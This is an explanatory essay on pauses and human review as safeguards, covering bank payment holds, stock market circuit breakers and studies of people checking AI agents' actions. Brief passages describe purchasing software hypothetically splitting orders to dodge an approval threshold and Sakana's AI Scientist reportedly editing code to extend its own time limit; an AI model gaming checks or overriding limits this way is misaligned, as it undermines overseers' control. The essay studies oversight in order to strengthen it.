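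The trusted person makes the scheme protect better against a digital arrest, since the criminals would have to deceive somebody who isn't on the call. But the scheme is voluntary, and people who don't expect to fall for a fraud have little reason to join. It also excludes transfers through the Unified Payments Interface, India's instant payment system. The draft is open for comment until 14 December 2026, and most of it would take effect in July 2027, according to MK's *RBI draft*.

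The central bank has also proposed holding money after it arrives. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reports that banks could immediately hold sums linked to fraud, and the account holder would have 20 days to explain the transaction. Most payers would face no delay, but an innocent shopkeeper who received stolen money could be unable to spend it for weeks.

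### Delaying every payment or only suspicious ones

The burden on honest payers depends mainly on how many of their payments the bank holds. Suppose that one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, that the average fraud costs 80,000 rupees, and that an hour's delay stops a fifth of frauds. Delaying every transfer would then save an average of 1.6 rupees per transfer, so the rule would be worthwhile only if the average delay did less harm than that. If the bank could pick out a group of transfers in which one in 50 was fraudulent, delaying only those would save an average of 320 rupees per delayed transfer.

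These illustrative numbers show why a bank might hold suspicious payments for days while letting ordinary ones through at once. But a targeted delay misses any fraud that looks like a normal payment. A bank also has to keep updating its tests, because criminals learn to split large transfers into smaller ones.

### Choosing what silence means

Cancellation rights protect few people when they depend on buyers acting without a reminder. Under an opt-in rule, a sale goes through only if the buyer confirms it. This is the better default for pressured sales if most contented buyers would confirm. Suppose 40 of every 100 buyers would be better off without the product, and only four of them cancel. The other 36 keep something they don't want. Under opt-in, if none of the 40 confirms and 12 of the 60 contented buyers forget to, those 12 miss a purchase they wanted, but most could buy the product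 again. The case for opt-in would be weaker if sellers pressured many of the 40 into confirming, or if only a few buyers were unhappy to begin with.

Goods bought unseen are different, because a buyer who has to confirm before delivery knows no more than when they ordered. A right to return the goods lets them see what they bought before deciding whether to keep it. A reminder shortly before the return deadline would help those who meant to send something back and forgot, and would cost an online shop almost nothing.

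The default for an unconfirmed bank transfer should depend on which mistake is easier to undo, as it should when an automated system asks to act and gets no answer. A customer can usually resend an honest payment that the bank cancelled, but money sent to a criminal may be gone for good. This favours cancelling a highly suspicious transfer if nobody confirms it. The great majority of payments are honest, however, so holding every payment for a second confirmation would mostly make customers late with bills such as rent.

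## Trading halts and speed limits in automated markets

When a stock exchange halts trading, it stops everyone at once, including people who were about to buy, whereas a bank that holds a payment delays only one customer. Much of the halted trading is between computers that can respond within milliseconds, so halts also let us study what a pause can do when traders hardly need time to think.

### How American trading halts work

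The United States introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day the previous October. Under the current rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission explains in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7 per cent stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 6,000 on Monday, the triggers on Tuesday would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

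Exchanges set a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and block trades outside it. For a large company's share averaging $100, the band is usually 5 per cent, so the share can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Those 15 seconds give the price a chance to recover without a pause. An earlier version of the rule had no such step. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a panel of academics and former regulators, pointed out that one mistaken trade could therefore stop trading in a share for five minutes, even if buyers had come back at once.

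In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, Kodres gives two reasons for keeping trading halts even if they don't prevent large price falls. First, traders can reconsider their orders during a halt, and new buyers may appear. Second, exchanges can process a backlog of trades, and the clearing house, which stands behind each trade in case one side can't pay, can check its members' finances and ask them for more money. This second benefit doesn't depend on anybody changing their mind about what a share is worth.

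The length of a halt depends on which of these jobs takes longest. Until 2013, a 10 per cent fall could stop the American market for an hour, partly because the New York Stock Exchange had once needed that long to reopen. The advisory committee thought that ten minutes might be enough for electronic trading, and that a needlessly long halt could add to uncertainty.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

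The best-known trading halt lasted five seconds, during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts that let traders bet on the S&P 500 or protect themselves against a fall in it. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

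At 2:32 p.m. a large fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made the program sell faster.

Buyers were already scarce. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes what SEC and CFTC staff found in the order book, the list of offers waiting to be accepted. Offers to buy the E-mini covered about 100,000 contracts on the morning of May 6, 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and only about 1,000 some four minutes later. Its price fell by 5 per cent in five minutes.

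At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. By 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the fall.

Five seconds is too short for anyone to study a market, so if the pause worked, it must have worked in some other way. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction that matched the waiting orders at a single price. The pause was mainly meant to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

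Suppose that buyers have bid for ten contracts at $100, ten at $99 and so on down to $91. If orders to sell 100 contracts arrive together, continuous trading fills every bid and takes the price to $91 almost instantly. If trading stops and buyers add bids for 90 contracts at $98, the auction can sell all 100 at $98. The pause has only given buyers time to respond, and the sellers haven't reconsidered their orders.

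The timing of the sales fits this explanation. The fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards. Because it was selling more than twice as fast while the price was rising, the recovery must have come from buyers.

Those buyers probably included more than the fastest traders. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who bought and sold within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. Slides on an earlier version of the study, also titled *The Flash Crash*, show that on the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders, who use very fast computers, tended to trade in the direction of a price move for the first five seconds and against it after ten. A five-second stop may therefore also have outlasted some of their selling, though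 nobody has shown that it did.

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, said the pause ultimately led to the market's recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but the advisory committee also concluded that the pause had worked well. Neither could compare the crash with one in which trading had continued. The price had fallen so far without any matching news that bargain hunters might have returned anyway. The market remained fragile. According to FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of contracts on offer stayed much lower than before.

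The committee doubted that five seconds would be enough if bad news had caused the fall. Many firms' trading programs had shut down during the crash, and senior staff had to review what had happened before restarting them. The committee therefore recommended that the authorities consider a longer pause if the short one failed to attract buyers.

### Why some shares kept falling

The pause in futures trading did not protect individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels. Shares in Procter & Gamble, the household goods maker, were down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later. Almost 500,000 changed hands in that minute, and the price rose by more than 25 per cent over the next five minutes.

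Berman's team interviewed the firms that normally stood ready to buy. The firms had pulled back because prices were moving too fast, they had reached their own risk limits, or they suspected that their data was wrong. In effect, many of them had separately paused to think, at different times, while automatic sell orders kept arriving.

Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that people can't see the field. Everyone could see if they all did the same. The SEC introduced a common pause for each share the following month for this reason. It is a good argument for stopping both sides together, but it doesn't show how long the stop should last.

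Later research found mixed effects. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the new single-share pauses in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), using order records from the Nasdaq exchange. The pauses tended to break short-term price trends and helped prices reflect new information, but afterwards prices swung more widely and the gap between buying and selling prices grew. Moise (2023) reports that single-share pauses during the Covid crisis interfered with trading and split the market up.

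A pause can correct a price without calming trading. This makes sense if traders use the time to take in news they still disagree about. A regulator who judged such a pause only by how calm trading was afterwards would count it as a failure, even if it had kept people from selling at an absurd price.

### How a halt can speed up a fall

When prices get close to the trigger for a halt, traders may rush to sell before they are locked in, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a model that doesn't require traders to panic or misunderstand the rule.

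The model has two investors who disagree about how much a share will pay at the end of the day. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares. While the market is open, the price is a kind of average of their valuations, with more weight on the richer investor's. If the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day.

Once the market has closed, nobody can sell, however bad the news gets, so an investor with borrowed money could lose everything. The optimist therefore wants to repay any debt before the market closes. This requires selling shares to the pessimist, who will buy them only at a price the pessimist considers fair. As a result, the price at the moment of closure depends only on the pessimist's valuation, no matter how little of the wealth the pessimist owns.

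Suppose the optimist thinks the share is worth $100 and the pessimist thinks it is worth $98.50. If the optimist has 90 per cent of the wealth, the normal price in the model is about $99.85, and the approaching closure would lower it to $98.50. If they were equally rich, the normal price would be about $99.24, so the drop would be smaller. The halt lowers the price most when pessimists have little money, because their view then has little effect on the normal price.

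The optimist can foresee this and so starts selling before the price reaches the trigger. These sales push the price closer to the trigger, which gives the optimist more reason to sell. An earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), gives an example with a trigger at a 5 per cent fall. A quarter of the way through the day, price swings near the trigger are almost twice as large as they would be without a halt. Three-quarters of the way through, they are about one and a half times as large, because a late closure locks people in for less time.

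A 15-minute halt should cause less of a rush than one that lasts all day. The model leaves out most of the problems halts are meant to solve, such as traders not knowing what is happening, so it shows the harms of a halt better than the benefits. In the model, a halt can still do more good than harm if people are mostly betting on mistaken beliefs, because it limits their losses, but it does more harm if they are trading for good reasons, such as to reduce a risk they can't bear.

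The team also examined E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that price swings and trading volume rose as the market approached a trigger, and that the swings grew faster the closer it came. The model predicts this pattern. But markets usually become more turbulent as they fall, even where no halt is possible, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern the trigger caused.

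### China's four days

After its share prices crashed in 2015, China introduced trading halts on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of leading shares, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

Monday 4 January was the first day of trading under the rule. The index reached the 5 per cent trigger at 1:12 p.m., and trading resumed 15 minutes later. The index then reached 7 per cent in less than seven minutes. On Thursday the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed for the day within a few minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule the next day, after four trading days.

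The two triggers were too close together. When trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would stop it until the next morning. Anyone who might need to sell that day had a strong reason to sell as soon as the market reopened, and the halt gave them time to prepare the order.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, used second-by-second records of Chinese futures to look for a magnet effect. Sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely as the index neared a trigger. The researchers found no such relationship in an earlier period when the index moved just as far but China had no trading halts. Near a trigger, traders also became more eager to trade immediately, while the supply of offers for them to accept didn't change significantly.

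However, ordinary price swings did not grow as the trigger approached, whereas Chen and colleagues found that they did in America. Four days of trading is also very little data, and investors were nervous after the crash. China's rule failed in the same way twice in a week, which is strong evidence against that particular rule but doesn't show that a wider trigger would have failed too.

Market-wide halts can also spread price falls from one share to another. Liu (2023) found that, in the last few minutes before the market closed on 4 January, falls in one group of shares tended to precede falls in another by three seconds. When a fall in the index can halt all trading, the owner of a healthy company's shares has a reason to sell if other companies' shares are pulling the index down. Pausing one share at a time avoids this problem but lets traders move their selling elsewhere.

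Chen and colleagues conclude that old prices can make a tight trigger look much safer than it is, because those prices come from a time when nobody was trying to sell ahead of a halt. A regulator who sees that falls of 5 per cent were rare in the old record might therefore underestimate how often a 5 per cent trigger would halt trading.

### Evidence from March 2020

American regulators had used a market-wide halt only once before 2020. On 27 October 1997 the market stopped for 30 minutes, fell rapidly when it reopened, and closed early. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent trigger four times in ten days. The exchanges describe what happened in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

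| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Rose, then fell back | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Rose somewhat, then fell | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | 5.2% |

The index never reached the second trigger at 13 per cent, but on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The prospects of many companies really were getting worse, and a 15-minute halt could not change that, so the lower closes don't mean that the halts failed.

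The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. It was partly judging its members' own rules, since it consisted of the exchanges and Wall Street's own regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, reached a similar view in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* (2022). It compared trading before and after the halts and found that prices became steadier and selling pressure eased. It also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before a halt instead of rushing to sell.

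The federation's study found mixed results. Firms that offer to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single share. Investment Executive adds that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Comparing the minutes before and after a halt can also overstate its benefit, since a market that has just fallen by 7 per cent may well be calmer a quarter of an hour later even without a halt.

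*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to address this problem with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change around an event with the change in a comparison group. Prices swung more when the market reopened, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But people also traded more, and especially bought the shares that had fallen furthest. Both studies can be right if trading was briefly unstable after the reopening and the new buyers then steadied prices.

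The magnet effect is harder to settle. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month and found that prices moved faster and faster before the trigger, but trading volume fell in most cases. This looks more like buyers withdrawing, so that each sale moved the price further, than like sellers rushing to sell. The result may be the same for someone trying to sell, but a rule that discouraged selling would not fix a shortage of buyers.

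There was little time to observe a rush before most of the American halts, because three of them began within six minutes of the market opening, one just a second after 9:30 a.m. Futures had already fallen to their overnight limit before each of these openings. The exchanges have since widened that limit, and after a halt, futures now resume trading five minutes before shares do, so traders have a recent price to go by.

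Hui Chen told Vereckey that the March data showed no obvious signs that the market had stopped working, and that the market would probably have managed without the halts. Chen would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence of disorder rather than the size of a fall. For example, the shortage of buyers on 6 May 2010 would have justified a halt, but a large fall with plenty of trading on both sides might not justify one.

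The S&P 500 came close to a trading halt again on 4 April 2025, when it fell by about 6 per cent after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. A fall of 7 per cent would have triggered a halt. A strong magnet effect, in which traders sell faster as a halt approaches, might have pushed the index to that threshold, but one day is weak evidence for or against the effect. Japan briefly halted trading in share futures on 7 April.

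### Slowing every trade

Some economists would slow the market at all times. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made the best-known proposal in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They object that exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so being a few millionths of a second faster can be worth a great deal.

Suppose a firm offers to sell a fund at $100.01. News then raises the price of futures, and the fund is suddenly worth $100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine other traders, all equally fast, try to buy at the old price. The firm has only a one in ten chance of getting its message in first, and it has to charge ordinary investors a little more to cover the losses. Buying faster equipment helps only until the other traders buy it too.

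Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and matching each batch at a single price. The firm could then usually cancel in time. If it didn't, the other traders would have to outbid one another, and the price would rise towards $100.05. Being faster would matter only when news arrived just before the end of a batch. With a speed advantage of *d* and batches of length *b*, that happens in a share *d*/*b* of cases. For an advantage of 100 millionths of a second and batches of a tenth of a second, the share is one in a thousand.

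The tenth of a second between batches helps by making traders compete on price instead of speed, not by giving them time to think. But someone who wants to trade immediately has to wait for the next batch and doesn't know exactly what the price will be.

Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders in batches throughout the day, most recently every five seconds, but it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The switch is a reason to doubt that exchanges will adopt batches voluntarily, but it is a poor test of the proposal. Taiwan's batches were 50 times as long as those Budish and colleagues propose. The switch also came during the pandemic crash, so a simple comparison of trading before and after it would mix the effects of the switch with those of the crash.

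The American exchange IEX uses a much shorter delay of 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), which it creates by sending incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay is useful because it doesn't apply to some of the exchange's own work. While a fast trader's message is still in the cable, IEX can check prices on other exchanges and update certain orders that follow those prices. If those updates were delayed equally, the fastest trader would keep the same advantage.

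### What carries over to other automated systems

The principle behind IEX's design applies well beyond finance. A delay before an automated system acts is useful only if something that could change the outcome can happen during the delay. One second may be enough for another program to check the action, but if a person has to read a log and call a colleague, a five-second delay only postpones the action.

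The pause also has to cover every route to the same result. The US government's inquiry into the 1987 crash recognized that halting trading in shares but not in futures would send traders to the futures market. A company has the same gap if it delays large payments from one program but lets another make them immediately.

Fixed triggers can change behaviour before anyone reaches them. Suppose a company's purchasing software has to wait for approval of any order above £10,000, and its designers reward it for finishing quickly. It might learn to split a large order into several orders of £9,000. Unlike traders in a magnet effect, who rush towards the trigger, the software would be avoiding it. In both cases, planners would be mistaken to rely on records from before the rule to predict behaviour under it.

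Other benefits of a trading halt depend on other traders. A share that falls too far becomes a bargain, so they have a reason to look for the mistake and correct it. The exchange doesn't have to find them or tell them what to check. But if a program is about to delete a company's customer records, no outsider profits from stepping in, so the company has to assign someone to do it.

Markets reopen automatically after most halts, which is fairly safe because a sale still needs a willing buyer. Resuming automatically after a delay is riskier for a program that deletes records, because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

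## Giving a person time to check a machine's decision

Records from software developers and insurance doctors suggest that people assigned to check a program's actions often barely look at them, even when they aren't rushed by a deadline. Companies that assign these reviewers usually assume they will use whatever time a pause gives them.

### Approving commands out of habit

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of prompts asking for permission to act. Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful proposals that a reviewer stops.

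Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how often people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The catch rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

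The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading after clicking "yes" dozens of times without any harm. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, and developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. However, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The exact rate may not hold elsewhere, but even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still let most of them through.

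Developers working on their own projects show similar impatience with permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Sixty-two per cent of users had either switched to a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. A compulsory ten-second delay on every prompt would give these users another reason to avoid the prompts.

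Reviewers' impatience makes some sense. If reading a command properly takes 20 seconds and one command in 2,000 is dangerous, a diligent reviewer would spend about 11 hours reading for each dangerous command they found. That is worthwhile if the command would have wiped a customer database, but the reviewer could go for weeks without seeing any benefit.

### Denying claims in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets that ProPublica described.

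At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if each had taken five minutes. A former Cigna doctor explains in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* how such speeds were possible: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna members sued, arguing that the company had failed to give claims the thorough and fair review that state rules require. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. If a claim's only problem is a wrong code, a doctor may not need the patient's file to see it. So the recorded times don't show how many denials were wrong, though they are too short for doctors to have weighed each patient's case.

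A minimum review time would have slowed the system without necessarily making it fairer. If the software had held each denial for a minute, the doctors could have spent that minute on something else and then clicked to approve the denial. Recorded times can show that nobody had time to read a file, but even a long review time doesn't prove that anyone read it.

### Making people think before they accept advice

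Researchers have tried to get reviewers to use their checking time by making them think before they accept a machine's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. This approach, called cognitive forcing, came from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

One early approach was to slow the machine down. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, found that waiting for an algorithm's answer helps people judge it. They argue that fast responses suit a word processor, but slower ones may be better when an algorithm is helping someone decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole.

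In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose healthier substitutes for ingredients. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it to appear, and some saw it only if they asked. On average, these methods reduced overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) more than showing an explanation alongside the suggestion did.

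Forcing also had drawbacks. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, though those who don't probably need more help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing made people less likely to follow suggestions, whether correct or wrong.

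That last drawback matters more as the machine improves. Suppose an AI is wrong in five cases out of 100, and a reviewer normally accepts four of those five mistakes. If forcing leads the reviewer to catch two of the four but also to reject three correct answers, errors rise by one. Forcing is still worthwhile if a missed mistake kills a patient and a wrongly rejected answer only leads to a second opinion.

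Waiting helped in these experiments, but a 20-second delay did not improve people's answers to Isler and colleagues' trick questions. One possible reason is that people waiting for advice can use the time to work out their own answer before the machine's answer can influence it. Someone waiting to confirm an answer they already believe has much less reason to think.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which extra time made people less likely to stick with whichever answer came first. When people saw an AI's prediction at the outset, those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. When people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's. A reviewer checking a program's proposal normally sees the proposal first, so extra time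 could help, but the people in these experiments were not experts in their tasks.

### Mixed results since then

Later experiments with cognitive forcing have been less encouraging. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition on Biased AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Vejandla and colleagues, 2026) tested three forcing methods on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from a biased AI. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), none of the methods reduced the influence of the bias. They failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

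In a similar setting, changing the advice worked better and required no extra waiting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When they received instructions from a biased system, both groups sent the police more often to emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the same system only flagged features of the case and left the choice to them, their decisions stayed unbiased.

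An experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings against chatbots that steer people towards particular choices. Without a warning, people followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 per cent, which was not clearly different from either figure. The experiment had only 150 people in five groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the writing.

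Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to overseeing an AI agent. They gave 214 people five writing jobs, such as analysing product reviews, for which an AI had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five plans contained a mistake, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

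People who named assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who answered the "what if" question. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked, so the direct comparisons don't show that either method helped. In interviews and ratings, people found the "what if" question more helpful, which suggests that a company shouldn't choose a method by asking reviewers which they prefer.

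In the raw figures, people who named assumptions gave the most accurate feedback on the plans. But after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that naming assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with just clicking. In the adjusted analysis, people also did better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, the opposite of the raw figures. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted inaccurate answers as accurate ones, in which case naming assumptions did help.

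*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes a gentler method, in which the AI explains only part of its suggestion and leaves people to work out the rest. In experiments on finding the shortest path through a network and on correcting spelling and grammar, people relied less on wrong answers when given a partial explanation than when given none. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that showing the complete solution worked even better. When a mistake is easy to see, making people hunt for it may only waste their time.

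### What people do while they wait

A delay can also make people think more highly of the machine's answers. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 240 people to do short writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each answer. The same AI model wrote all the answers. The length of the delay had no detectable effect on how often people sent new requests, edited them or copied the answers. But people rated the answers less thoughtful after 2-second waits (5.8 out of 7) than after the longer ones (6.1).

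Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they used the time productively, such as by rereading the instructions or planning their next question. The experiment did not test whether people caught mistakes, and ratings of trust did not differ significantly. Still, a designer who adds a delay to encourage scrutiny should avoid a message such as "analysing your request", which could lead reviewers to believe the machine has done the checking for them.

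In an emergency, advice that arrives late may not reach the person. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 clinicians to treat simulated injured children and decide whether each one needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each case description lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians then had 30 more seconds to finish answering. In some cases a simulated AI summarised the information as it came in. In others it also made recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

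Across 816 decisions, clinicians' odds of being right were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI. The summary alone made no significant difference. Neither kind of help slowed the clinicians down, and they ran out of time on only eight decisions.

However, in about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. When correct advice appeared in time, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 of 203 decisions, and kept a wrong answer they had already chosen in another 51. The recommendations therefore can't explain the whole benefit. Clinicians settled on some answers while the case description was still playing, before any recommendation was visible. Of these answers, 64 per cent were right in the cases with recommendations and 56 per cent in the cases with no AI. Differences between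 the cases or chance may have contributed.

Withholding a machine's advice until people have formed their own view keeps them from copying it, but some will act before they see it. A hospital can accept that trade-off more easily for a scan that a doctor will read tomorrow than for a bleeding child.

### Why a longer wait may not help

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied people who test AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a person can intervene in time only if they understand what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Extending a review from one minute to ten does not provide any of these conditions.

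Reviewers often lack the information they need to decide. A request to delete a folder looks the same whether or not a backup exists, so rereading it for ten minutes won't reveal whether there is one. If the program showed the date of the folder's last backup, the reviewer might be able to decide in five seconds.

Information is of little use to someone who can't interpret it. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists struggled to tell whether an AI's predictions were correct and made poor decisions when it was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* describes people as weighing the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that across the paper's five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem unaided.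 A reviewer who would have to redo an entire analysis to find the mistake will probably not do so, however much time they have.

Other reviewers know something is wrong but can't act on it. A junior employee may be allowed to stop the program but have a manager who complains whenever anyone does. Passi and Singh warn that such reviewers can be blamed for failures they had no real power to prevent, and want organisations to give reviewers time, training and authority together.

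A system that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because even capable reviewers may become complacent and see no reason to check it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined only 3 per cent.

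Financial incentives helped only partly. In a later experiment, people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Those with access to AI declined 8 per cent of the questions instead of 2 per cent, while people who faced the same payments without AI declined 41 per cent. A surgeon or a bank clerk has more to lose than ten cents, but higher stakes may not help a reviewer who feels sure that the machine is right. In another of the experiments, access to AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

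A warning may help more than a delay when reviewers are complacent. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that, in three experiments, people classifying images of tissue samples were less likely to adopt the AI's bias if they had been warned that it makes mistakes. A company could also tell reviewers which mistakes the system made last month, so they know what to look for.

### Fewer and larger decisions

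One counterargument is that people do scrutinise machines when a decision seems worth their attention. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A reviewer with an hour a day can spend 12 seconds on each of 300 commands or six minutes on each of ten plans, and six minutes is long enough to notice that the program has misunderstood the job.

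The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that people catch more dangerous actions in plans. A user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong colour scheme or because they have thought of something better. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure how often users caught them, but nobody ran the same test on plans. Users also see plans before the work starts, when interrupting the program causes little disruption, while a command may need approval when they are busy with something else.

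A good plan can also lead to a bad action. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who had approved a plan to run those experiments would have had no warning of this.

Reviewing plans is still a better use of attention than approving every command, as long as something else checks for dangerous steps along the way. Asking people to review less often may also make cognitive forcing easier to accept. People usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM, but professionals in fields such as medicine and law may tolerate it when the stakes are high. A doctor who must write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may be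 willing to do so for three difficult patients a day, but probably not for 100 routine ones.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of these conditions into legal duties. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses who should get credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

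Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the law requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration and border work is exempt from this two-person rule.

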